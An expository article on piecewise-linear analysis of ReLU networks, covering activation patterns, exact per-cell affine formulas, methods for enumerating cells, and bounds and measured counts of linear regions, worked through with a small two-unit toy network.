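# Piecewise-linear analysis of early neural-network layers: compact local formulas, coverage and R²

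## Piecewise-linear networks and what a local formula says

Piecewise-linear analysis is a method for studying a neural network by dividing its possible inputs into regions and writing a short formula for what the network computes in each one. It suits networks whose neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can behave in a very complicated way across all inputs, but within each of many small regions it computes just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

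A network of useful size has far too many of these regions for anyone to read the formula for each one. Most of the work therefore goes into finding a few short formulas that apply to a large share of inputs and closely approximate the network on those inputs.

### Neurons, layers and activation patterns

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. Its smallest working part is the neuron, or unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. With weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 1 and 3, the pre-activation is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. A weighted sum plus a constant is an affine function, though people in the field usually call it "linear". Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the inputs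 vary.

The neuron then applies the ReLU to its pre-activation. In an example from the university course page *Neural Networks*, the ReLU turns the list 2.4, −1.1, 0.7, −0.3 into 2.4, 0, 0.7, 0. A unit is "on" when its pre-activation is positive and "off" when it is negative. Conventions differ on whether a unit is on or off at exactly zero, but the output is zero either way. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

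Without ReLUs, any number of layers would reduce to one, because an affine function of an affine function is affine. For any single input, each ReLU either passes its number through unchanged (multiplying it by 1) or replaces it with zero (multiplying it by 0). The list of which units are on and which are off for that input is its activation pattern. When the pattern is fixed, every ReLU multiplies by a known constant, so each layer's outputs are affine in the previous layer's, and the whole network is affine in its input. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) point out in *REALM* that the changing pattern is therefore the network's only source of nonlinearity.

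### Cells and regions

All inputs that share an activation pattern form a cell, and the network is exactly affine on each cell. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes such inputs as following the same computational path. The walls of a cell are flat because each wall is where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero while the units before it keep their states.

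Some on/off patterns have no cell. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x + y + 1) and ReLU(x + y). Two units allow four patterns, but the second unit can't be on while the first is off, because x + y would have to be both above 0 and below −1. The other three patterns each have a cell, and these cells form parallel bands across the plane.

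Terminology varies across the literature. Many authors call a cell an "activation region" and use "linear region" for a set of inputs on which the function is linear. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that every activation region lies inside a linear region, which may contain several activation regions. This happens, for instance, when the next layer gives a unit a weight of zero, so switching the unit on or off changes nothing downstream. Cheng and colleagues use "regime" for a union of cells on which a network is approximately affine.

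"Region" has a looser meaning here than "cell" and refers to any set of inputs on which somebody proposes a formula. It may be one cell, a union of many, or a set such as "x1 greater than 0.5" that cuts across cells. This looser definition is useful because single cells are often worthless as explanations. The formula on a cell is exact, but the cell may contain only one training example. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) report such cells as a critical problem in networks with more parameters than they need.

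### What a local formula asserts

A local formula describes a target quantity inside the network, which may be the final output, the output of one neuron, or a neuron's pre-activation. It consists of a short expression and the region of inputs on which that expression is claimed to approximate the target. The formula can be right even if the expression fails badly outside this region, but the claim cannot be checked if no region is stated. The expression may be only approximate because the region spans several cells with slightly different affine functions, or because someone has dropped small terms to keep it readable.

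Three scores measure how good a local formula is. Coverage is the share of inputs the formula accounts for. R² measures how closely the formula follows the target's variation on those inputs, where 1 is a perfect fit. Term count is the number of variables in the formula.

An example with a single neuron shows why nobody should quote one of these measures alone. It compares four formulas for the target ReLU(x), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1.

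| Formula | Region | Coverage | R² | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x above 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| x | x above 0.98 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| x/2 + 1/4 | all inputs | 100% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1/4 | all inputs | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The second formula fits perfectly but is nearly useless. The fourth covers the whole range in the fewest possible terms, but it only gives the average. The third is the best straight line over the whole range. Its mean squared error is 1/48 and the target's variance is 5/48, so its R² is 0.8. It is a respectable summary, but it obscures the one interesting fact about the neuron, that it switches at zero. Whether the first or the third is the better description depends on what the reader wants to know.

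The number of terms in a formula matters much more with many inputs than with one, because a formula can cover a large region perfectly and still be unreadable. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, a user cannot reasonably be expected to see why the model made it, even when every weight is shown.

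Versions of these scores go back to the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik built decision trees that imitate a neural network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, multiplied the share of inputs reaching each node by the tree's rate of disagreement with the network there, and expanded the node with the highest product first. They also counted the nodes and symbols in each finished tree as a proxy for how hard it is to understand.

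### Imitating the network and predicting the truth

Craven and Shavlik also distinguished accuracy, which is agreement with the true answer, from fidelity, which is agreement with the network, whether the network is right or wrong. This distinction is central to evaluating local formulas. On a heart-disease data set, their tree matched the network on 94.1% of test cases and the true diagnosis on 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, their tree matched the true labels 87.6% of the time and the network only 85.7%. This second tree was a decent predictor, but it described its network less faithfully than the heart-disease tree did.

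A local formula describes the network, so it should be judged by its fidelity to the network. If the network has learned a bad rule, a good formula has to reproduce that rule. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier (not a neural network) that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An explanation designed to look sensible would have hidden this problem from the user, who needed to see it.

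Recent work can still blur the difference between matching a network and predicting the true labels. Cheng and colleagues first train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate a deeper one, then group its cells into regimes and fit a linear model in each. They fit these models mainly to the true labels, and they treat strong predictive performance as evidence that the imitating network is nearly affine within each regime. That evidence is indirect, because a linear model can predict the labels well in a regime where the network computes a different function. Only a direct comparison with the network's outputs would show whether the linear model matches it. For a neuron in the middle of a network, accuracy can't be measured at all, since no data set contains a true value for its pre-activation.

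### Where the idea comes from

A piecewise-linear function follows a different affine function on each of finitely many flat-sided regions. Listing every region with its function soon becomes unmanageable, so mathematicians looked for more compact representations. *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) dates the first "canonical" representation, a single expression built from absolute values, to 1977. In one of its examples, the expression x − |x + 1| + |x − 1| represents the function equal to x + 2 when x is below −1, −x when x is between −1 and 1, and x − 2 when x is above 1. ReLUs can replace the absolute values, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Tao and colleagues date the arrival of ReLUs in mainstream deep networks to 2010. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) cites the canonical representations of Chua and Deng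 as part of the background to its study of ReLU networks.

A ReLU network is a compact expression of a piecewise-linear function. Local formulas are meant to recover some of that function's regions and the linear function that applies on each. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm that translates a ReLU network into regions paired with linear functions, and presents the result as a possible path to interpretability.

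A second source is the local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one near a single input. The best-known method is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model with a capped number of non-zero weights. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any classifier, but the choice of weighting determines what counts as "near". Sudjianto and colleagues object that such methods often rest on crude assumptions and give results that are not fully reliable. They prefer to take both the regions and the formulas from the ReLU network's own weights. That seems right when the weights are available and the cells are not too small. When the cells are tiny, the analyst again has to choose which ones to group together.

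The third motive is to reverse-engineer networks, finding out what their parts do and how the parts combine. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued from an image-recognition network that one can read meaningful algorithms off the weights, such as the assembly of a curve detector from simpler line and curve detectors. Complete accounts remain rare even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases). The largest model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and its attempts to understand one with 432 have failed so far.

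### Why people start at the early layers

A target is harder to describe when more ReLUs lie between it and the input, since only those ReLUs can change its formula. A first-layer pre-activation has none before it, so one affine formula holds exactly for every input. After that neuron's own ReLU, the formula has two pieces, one for when the neuron is on and one for when it is off. A second-layer neuron takes input from many first-layer units, and its formula can change whenever any of them switches on or off. Sattelberg and colleagues plotted this for a small network trained to distinguish a disc from the ring around it. The lines where first-layer neurons cross zero are straight, while those for later neurons bend, but only where they meet a line from an earlier layer.

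Even a first-layer neuron can have a long exact formula. If the neuron reads a 28-by-28-pixel image, its formula can have 784 terms, so the formula may need shortening even when coverage and fit are perfect. Formulas for early layers also describe only what the network measures about its input, which may be far removed from its final decision.

### A toy network

The smallest useful example has two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one output:

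h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

z = h1 + h2

The first unit has weights 1 and 1, the second has weights 1 and −1, the output adds the two units, and every bias is zero. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent and uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, so an input is a random point in a square of area 4. The target is z. The network is untrained and there are no true labels, so fidelity is the only thing to measure. Sudjianto and colleagues use almost the same first layer on the same square, followed by a second layer of four units.

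At the input (0.5, 0.25) both units are on, with h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0.25, so z = 1. At (0.2, −0.6) the first pre-activation is −0.4 and the second is 0.8, so only the second unit is on and z = 0.8. At (−0.5, 0.25) both units are off and z = 0.

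## Reading exact regions and formulas off the weights

For any input, a ReLU network's weights determine the affine formula the network follows there and the cell where that formula holds. Matrix multiplication is enough to find both, without sampling or fitting. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) built an interpretation method called OpenBox on this calculation. Later methods repeat the calculation and differ mainly in which cells they apply it to.

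### From an activation pattern to a formula

Let W1 be the first layer's weight matrix, with one row per unit and one column per input, and let b1 be the layer's bias vector. W2 and b2 are the second layer's weights and biases, and so on. At an input x, the first layer's pre-activations are W1 x + b1.

The activation pattern enters the calculation as a mask S1, a diagonal matrix with one diagonal entry for each first-layer unit, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For every input in the cell, multiplying the first layer's pre-activations by S1 gives the same result as applying the ReLUs.

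For a network with two hidden layers, the steps are:

1. Run the input through the network and record the masks S1 and S2.
2. Set A1 = W1 and c1 = b1. The first layer's pre-activations are A1 x + c1.
3. Compute A2 = W2 S1 A1 and c2 = b2 + W2 S1 c1. The second layer's pre-activations are A2 x + c2.
4. Compute A3 = W3 S2 A2 and c3 = b3 + W3 S2 c2. The network's output is A3 x + c3.
5. For each hidden unit, write one inequality. The unit's pre-activation, as given by its row in step 2 or 3, is at least 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off.

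A deeper network needs more rounds of step 3. Substituting each line into the next gives the whole map at once:

effective weights = W3 S2 W2 S1 W1

effective bias = b3 + W3 S2 b2 + W3 S2 W2 S1 b1

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) gives the formulas in this form. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction that the step-by-step version works at any depth. The bias formula is longer because each layer's bias passes only through the layers after it.

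Each row of A2 x + c2 is an exact formula for one second-layer neuron in terms of the original inputs, so an analyst who wants only that formula can stop at this step. Because the formula depends on S1 but not on S2, it holds wherever the first-layer pattern is the same, which may be a much larger set than one cell of the full network.

The output formula can also be found more quickly from derivatives. Sattelberg and colleagues point out that the effective weights are the network's derivatives with respect to its inputs, which standard machine-learning software computes automatically. The constant is the output minus the product of the effective weights and the input. For a single output, this method takes little more computation than running the network, but it does not give the inequalities that bound the cell.

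A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns the output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The affine formula gives the scores, and applying the softmax to them gives the probabilities. Chu and colleagues therefore treat a network as a collection of linear classifiers, one for each cell.

Other common components fit the same scheme. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of zero, so the mask contains that slope in place of 0. Wei and colleagues also include convolutional layers, which are affine maps with many zero weights, and batch normalization, which is a fixed affine rescaling after training. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid do not fit because they have no switching point, and therefore no exact affine pieces.

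### The toy network in full

For the toy network, the masked product adds the weight rows of the units that are on. These rows are (1, 1) for h1 and (1, −1) for h2. When both units are on, the sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), so z = 2·x1. The sum is (1, 1) when only h1 is on, (1, −1) when only h2 is on, and (0, 0) when neither is on.

The inequalities come from the same two rows. The first unit switches where x1 + x2 = 0 and the second where x1 − x2 = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles of equal area.

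| Units on | Cell | Formula for z | Test point | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | right: x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| h1 | top: x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| h2 | bottom: x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | (0.2, −0.6) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| none | left: x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.25) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

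Points on a diagonal belong to two cells, but their formulas agree there. Where x1 = x2 and both are positive, 2·x1 equals x1 + x2.

Finding where a deeper unit switches requires each cell's formula as well as its inequalities. Suppose a further ReLU unit had z − 1 as its pre-activation. In the right-hand cell this is 2·x1 − 1, so the unit would switch at x1 = 0.5. It would switch where x1 + x2 = 1 in the top cell and where x1 − x2 = 1 in the bottom cell. In the left-hand cell its pre-activation is always −1, so it would never turn on. The unit's boundary is therefore a line with three straight pieces, which would split three of the four cells in two and give seven cells in total.

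### Cells as lists of inequalities

Each linear inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. A cell is the intersection of its half-spaces, so it is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. If two inputs share an activation pattern, every input on the segment between them shares it too.

The list from step 5 has one inequality for each hidden unit, and analysts usually add limits on the inputs, such as the range of a pixel. Many of these inequalities are redundant because the others already imply them. The right-hand cell of the toy network starts with six inequalities, two from the hidden units and four from the edges of the square, but the cell is a triangle, so three are enough to define it.

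Linear programming can identify the redundant inequalities. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to a list of linear inequalities, and standard software solves it efficiently. To test x2 ≤ 1, we remove it from the list and find the largest x2 that the other five inequalities allow. The maximum is 1, at the corner (1, 1), so x2 ≤ 1 excludes nothing more and can be dropped. The same test eliminates x2 ≥ −1 and x1 ≥ −1. We keep x1 ≤ 1 because the cell would extend to the right without end if we removed it.

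Chu and colleagues trim their lists with a method that Caron, McDonald and Ponic published in 1989, and the trimmed lists can be very short. They trained one network with ten hidden units to distinguish pictures of ankle boots from pictures of bags, keeping its weights non-negative and mostly zero. The cell with the most training images has only two walls that come from hidden units. Chu and colleagues display the pixel weights behind such walls as pictures to explain why an image belongs to that cell, whereas the formula describes how the network scores images in the cell.

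### Finding every cell

The simplest way to list all the cells is to try every on/off pattern and discard those that no input can produce. Preto and Finger start from this idea in their translation algorithm, which takes a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose outputs are clipped to the same range. A clipped output can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so a network with N hidden units and one output has 3 × 2^N candidate regions. With 50 hidden units, that is about 3.4 quadrillion.

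Most of the candidate regions are empty, and the algorithm doesn't have to build them all. It adds inequalities one layer at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input still satisfies them. If none does, it drops that combination and every pattern in later layers that extends it. It also checks whether each unit can switch within the permitted inputs. A unit that is always on or always off needs one branch instead of two.

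Preto and Finger ran the algorithm on 1,100 randomly generated networks with at most 50 hidden units. The largest count was 1,852 non-empty regions, a tiny fraction of the candidates, for a network with ten inputs and five hidden layers of ten units. The networks were untrained and their weights came from a narrow range, so the counts are weak evidence about trained networks of the same size.

The two researchers have since dropped this step. They had wanted the regions as an intermediate stage in translating networks into logical formulas, which software can use to verify a network's properties. In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) translate each neuron separately without listing the regions. Their new method handles networks of 500 neurons in under five seconds on average. However, they acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret large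 logical formulas.

Wei and colleagues keep the full list and search for it differently. Given a trained network and a bounded set of inputs, such as a box, their tool AffineLens returns every cell within that set, with the cell's inequalities and a point inside it. The search starts with the first layer. A linear program finds which units can switch inside the set, and the tool identifies the cell that contains a chosen starting point. It then crosses each wall of that cell into the neighbouring cell and repeats this from each new cell until no unvisited neighbours remain. Removing redundant inequalities makes repeated cells easier to detect. Each first-layer cell then becomes the input set for a search of the second layer, as the four triangles would for the extra unit in the toy example.

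The search finds every cell that has nonzero volume. Within a convex region, a straight line can join any two of these cells, and a slight adjustment makes it cross one wall at a time, so there is always a route from the starting cell to every other.

Finding the exact regions takes a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the running time, with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of layers in its exponent. For four hidden layers of 32 units and four inputs, the bound is roughly 10^26 linear programs. The actual search needed far fewer, but it still found 2,294,901 cells. A single hidden layer of 64 units had 742 cells with two inputs and 2,149,855 with five. For image classifiers, they counted only the cells visible in a projection onto two randomly chosen input dimensions.

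### Visiting only the cells that data reach

OpenBox avoids the search by finding only the cells that contain at least one training example. It runs each training example through the trained network and, if the activation pattern is new, computes and stores the cell's formula and inequalities.

The OpenBox algorithm that Chu and colleagues published does not enumerate every region, although Barua and colleagues describe it that way. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of examples and, for fixed hidden layers, to the number of inputs. One of Chu and colleagues' networks takes 784 pixels and has hidden layers of eight and two units. By their formula, an image with a new pattern needs 6,288 multiplications to find the pattern and 15,700 to compute the maps. Even if all 8,000 training images had different patterns, the total would be about 176 million, which is very little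 for a modern computer.

Chu and colleagues ran OpenBox on three data sets, training one ordinary network and one with non-negative, sparse weights on each. OpenBox found 78 cells in the ordinary network for boots and bags, and 23 in the one for coats and pullovers. In a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, it found 266 cells for 20,000 points. Chu and colleagues attribute these low counts to strong correlations between neurons. That may be part of the reason, but OpenBox also counts only the cells that contain training data. If the eight first-layer units in an image network have linearly independent weights, each of their 256 on/off patterns occurs for some 784-number input, though perhaps not for one that resembles a training image.

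In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one cell contains 7,874 of the 8,000 training images (over 98%), and its linear classifier labels 89.4% of them correctly. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, got 84.7% on the full training set, and the versions with non-negative, sparse weights got 71.1% and 78.2%. Chu and colleagues conclude that the network isolates a few difficult images, which makes the rest easier to separate.

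Their numbers do not support that explanation very well. If the formula from the large cell were applied to all 8,000 images and got the other 126 all wrong, it would still be right about 88% of the time, well ahead of all the logistic regressions. So most of the improvement comes from a better linear formula, and little from setting images aside. One exact formula gives a compact description of nearly everything the network does on its training data.

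ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), a method by Barua and colleagues, makes the same central calculation. Given a trained network and a set of inputs, it returns the exact map for each input. It then groups the inputs by activation pattern and reports which neurons are active and how much each input variable contributes to the result. The team applied it to five data sets with networks of 8, 12 and 28 hidden units.

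| Source | Goes in | Comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preto and Finger | a network with clipped outputs | every non-empty region and its formula | 50 hidden units, 10 inputs: 1,852 regions |
| Wei and colleagues | a network and a bounded set of inputs | every cell in that set, with a point inside | 128 hidden units, 4 inputs: 2,294,901 cells |
| Chu and colleagues | a network and its training data | the cells that contain training data, with formulas | 10 hidden units, 784 inputs: 78 cells |
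| Barua and colleagues | a network and chosen inputs | a formula for each input, grouped by cell | 28 hidden units, 57 inputs: 1,981 cells |

A list of cells collected from data can be incomplete, because new inputs can land in new cells. The last row of the table refers to a spam filter trained on about 3,700 emails, with an average of fewer than two per cell. When Barua and colleagues ran the test emails through it, the emails landed in 507 cells, 235 of which had contained no training email. With a single hidden layer of eight units, only 6 of 139 test cells were new. A particular email in a new cell can still be explained, because the map for that cell takes moments to compute. But new cells are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the stored list to describe the whole network.

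Proving that a network never produces some output requires checking every cell, including the small ones that sampling misses, but an analyst describing what the network usually does can ignore cells that no realistic input reaches. In high dimensions, that is nearly all of them. Short local formulas describe usual behavior, so visiting only the data's cells seems the right choice for them, provided the analyst checks the result on inputs not used to list the cells.

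### What an exact formula leaves out

Exact methods compare well with LIME, whose surrogates depend on random sampling. Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox and LIME on 600 images from each of their clothing data sets. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's surrogates differed from them, greatly so for coats and pullovers. Barua and colleagues repeated their Re3 and LIME explanations 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 ranked the input variables identically every time because its calculation involves no randomness. LIME's rankings for the spam filter had an average correlation of only 0.09 between runs.

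Explanations can change abruptly between similar inputs, even when each input always gets the same explanation. Chu and colleagues compared each test image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour, and only about half matched exactly. The other images had nearest neighbours in different cells.

The toy network shows how an exact formula can mislead. At (0.5, 0.25) the formula is 2·x1, which omits x2 because the x2 terms of the two units cancel. With x1 held at 0.5, this formula holds only while x2 stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If x2 rises to 0.75, the input crosses the region's boundary, the second unit switches off, and the cancellation ends. z is then 1.25, although 2·x1 is still 1.

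It therefore helps to report how far an input is from the nearest wall. The distance to a hidden unit's wall is the size of its pre-activation divided by the length of its row of effective weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the smallest of these distances is the one to report. At (0.5, 0.25) the nearest wall is x1 = x2, at a distance of 0.25/√2, or about 0.18. Barua and colleagues report distances of this kind for networks that classify iris flowers from four measurements. The median, in units of one standard deviation of a measurement, was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. However, their printed formula divides by the unit's own weights. Beyond the first layer, this gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs, not in the flower's measurements, so the figures for deeper units are hard to interpret.

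Tiny cells can be a severe problem with images. Sattelberg and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that nearly every image fell in its own cell. Barua and colleagues found between 9,921 and 9,996 cells in their MNIST networks, also almost one per image. The clothing networks took images of the same size but had far fewer cells because they had only ten hidden units.

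Even in a large cell, the formula has a coefficient for every input variable, and cancellations as neat as the one in the toy network are rare. Chu and colleagues show the coefficients for each class of clothing as a picture, and they concede that the pictures from their ordinary networks can be cluttered and hard to understand. The pictures from the networks with sparse weights were clearer.

The masked product helps somewhat with the number of cells by showing when neighboring cells can share a formula. Crossing a wall normally switches one unit, which changes one entry in one mask, so the formulas on the two sides differ only by a multiple of that unit's pre-activation. In the toy network, going from the right-hand cell to the top one replaces 2·x1 with 2·x1 − (x1 − x2), which is x1 + x2. If the multiple is small, or the pre-activation stays close to zero on both sides, one formula can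 cover both cells with little error.

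## How the number of regions grows after the first layer

A first-layer pre-activation has the same affine formula for every input, but each layer after that adds bends. A second-layer pre-activation bends along the straight boundaries where first-layer units switch. A third-layer pre-activation also bends along the second layer's boundaries, which are themselves bent.

In theory this process can produce an enormous number of cells. Trained networks produce far fewer, though often still too many to read.

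### Counting the cells of one layer

Each first-layer unit switches along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. With n units and d inputs, the number of cells is at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For ten units and two inputs, the maximum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

Drawing the ten lines one at a time gives the same answer. The empty plane is one cell. Each new line crosses all the earlier ones, which divide it into pieces, and each piece splits an existing cell in two. The first line therefore adds one cell, the second adds two, and so on up to the tenth, which adds ten, for a total of 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56.

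Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, note that hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in "general position". In the plane, this means no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Randomly drawn lines almost always qualify. But if all ten units have a bias of zero, their lines all pass through the origin and make only 20 cells. Limiting the inputs to a box also removes cells, because some of the lines cross outside it. The 64-unit layer in which Wei and colleagues found 742 cells could have had 2,081 over the whole plane.

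When there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals 2^n, so every on/off pattern can occur. The toy network has two units and two inputs, and all four patterns occur.

### Upper and lower bounds for deeper networks

Inside any one cell, the next layer's pre-activations are affine in the input, so that layer's boundaries are flat within the cell and the one-layer formula limits how many pieces they can make. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a recurrence for the total number of cells, which adds up the pieces that each new layer makes from every earlier cell. The total can never fall with depth. If every layer cuts every cell into at least C pieces, there are at least C^L cells after L layers, which is exponential growth when C is 2 or more.

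Multiplying the one-layer maxima gives an upper bound on the number of regions, which is 56 × 56 × 56 = 175,616 for two inputs and three hidden layers of ten units. The bound holds for any weights, but a network would reach it only if each layer divided every existing cell into the maximum number of pieces. The value of d for each layer is the smallest width before it, counting the input, so a narrow layer limits the maximum for every later layer. With ten inputs, a hidden layer of two units followed by one of ten gives a bound of 4 × 56 = 224 cells. Reversing the two layers raises the bound to 1,024 × 4 = 4,096.

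ReLU networks often can't reach even this bound, because a unit that is off outputs a constant zero, so the next layer's input varies less. *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network* (Montens, 2026) gives a tighter bound by Serra and colleagues that accounts for the off units. If we add one second-layer unit to the toy network, the simple bound is 4 × 2 = 8 regions. But the new unit receives the same input everywhere in the cell where both first-layer units are off, so it can't split that cell. It can split each of the other three in two, which gives 7 regions, the number found earlier for a unit with pre-activation z − 1.

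Lower bounds tell us how many cells the best choice of weights can achieve. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, presents one that Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014. It assumes that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. For L hidden layers of n units, some network has at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × (C(n,0) + … + C(n,d))

linear regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. With two inputs and three layers of ten, this is 625 × 56 = 35,000. The true maximum for this architecture is therefore between 35,000 and 175,616. A single layer with the same 30 units can have at most 466 cells.

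The proof relies on a specially built network, which *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU Regression Neural Networks* (2025) gives in explicit equations. Each layer folds the input space so that several parts of it overlap, and any cut the next layer makes appears in all of them. With one input between 0 and 1, two units can compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying the same function to its own output gives two peaks, and applying it again gives four. Ten layers of two units make 1,024 straight pieces this way, compared with at most 21 for one layer of 20 units. The folds line up only if the weights match from layer to layer, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce such weights.

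### Seven cells, four functions

A neuron can be simpler than the number of cells suggests. Let u = ReLU(z − 1) be the unit that split the toy network's four triangles into seven cells.

| First-layer units on | u | Formula for u | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | on | 2·x1 − 1 | 18.75% |
| h1 and h2 | off | 0 | 6.25% |
| h1 | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | 6.25% |
| h1 | off | 0 | 18.75% |
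| h2 | on | x1 − x2 − 1 | 6.25% |
| h2 | off | 0 | 18.75% |
| none | off | 0 | 25% |

The seven cells have only four different formulas, because the four cells where u is off share one. Those four cells form a six-sided region covering 68.75% of the square. The pre-activation z − 1 also has four formulas, one for each first-layer cell, because u switches on or off only after z − 1 is computed.

Published region counts use different definitions of "linear region". *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six. It gives an example network with two inputs and six hidden units, which has 7 regions if every on/off pattern counts, 5 if patterns that occur only along a line are excluded, 4 if the regions are the fewest convex pieces on which the function is affine, and 3 if all inputs with the same affine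 function form one region. The last count is usually the most relevant for writing local formulas, because it is the number of distinct formulas.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that depth also makes regions harder to count. For a network with one hidden layer, a fast algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, but counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, so an efficient method for that is also very unlikely to exist.

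### Measured counts

In *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) counted regions in networks with two inputs and three hidden layers. They trained each network for 100 passes through 1,000 points. One data set had two interlocking half-moons, and the other had five classes.

| Units per layer | Before training | After training, half-moons | After training, five classes |
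|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206 | 467 | 436 |
| 32 | 1,151 | 1,725 | 2,505 |
| 64 | 4,112 | 7,082 | 8,579 |

Training roughly doubled most of the counts. The lower bound above implies that some choice of weights would give the smallest of these architectures at least 561,152 regions, more than a thousand times as many as Qi and Wei found.

Training can also remove regions. Qi and Wei trained the 32-unit network on random points with random labels for 50,000 passes. With 500 points, the number of regions rose from 1,151 to 4,212, but with 10,000 points it fell from 1,152 to 35. They attribute the drop to the data being too complex for the network to fit.

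Montens trained networks of one to five hidden layers on the two-input half-moons data and fitted a curve to the number of regions. The count grew roughly as the square of the total number of neurons, with an exponent of 1.99 for one layer and 2.15 for five. On the four-input iris data, the exponents were between 4.21 and 4.36 for one to three layers. In these small networks, the number of inputs affected the growth rate much more than the depth did.

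Montens also derives a formula for the expected number of regions with random weights, but it can't be right. For one layer of ten units with two inputs, it gives 92 regions, although ten lines can divide the plane into at most 56. The derivation treats the bias as an extra input and counts regions where that input is negative, which never happens in the network. The measured exponents do not depend on this formula.

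Goujon and colleagues give a sounder theoretical reason for the modest counts. They count the regions that a path through the input space of a randomly weighted network crosses per unit of length. The expected number is at most proportional to width times depth, so it does not grow exponentially with depth. This result assumes that the layers do not, on average, stretch distances much. Under this assumption, each cell is smaller by the time it reaches a later layer, so that layer's boundaries are less likely to cross it.

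### How many cells hold a single data point

Even a modest number of cells is too many if each contains only one example. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measures this with a "redundancy ratio", the number of examples minus the number of occupied cells, all divided by the number of examples. The ratio is 0 when every example has its own cell, and it was almost 0 for several standard image classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

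This can happen without depth. He et al. trained 115 networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST. In the narrowest networks, nearly all images shared cells and the ratio was close to 1. The ratio fell to almost 0 as the layer widened.

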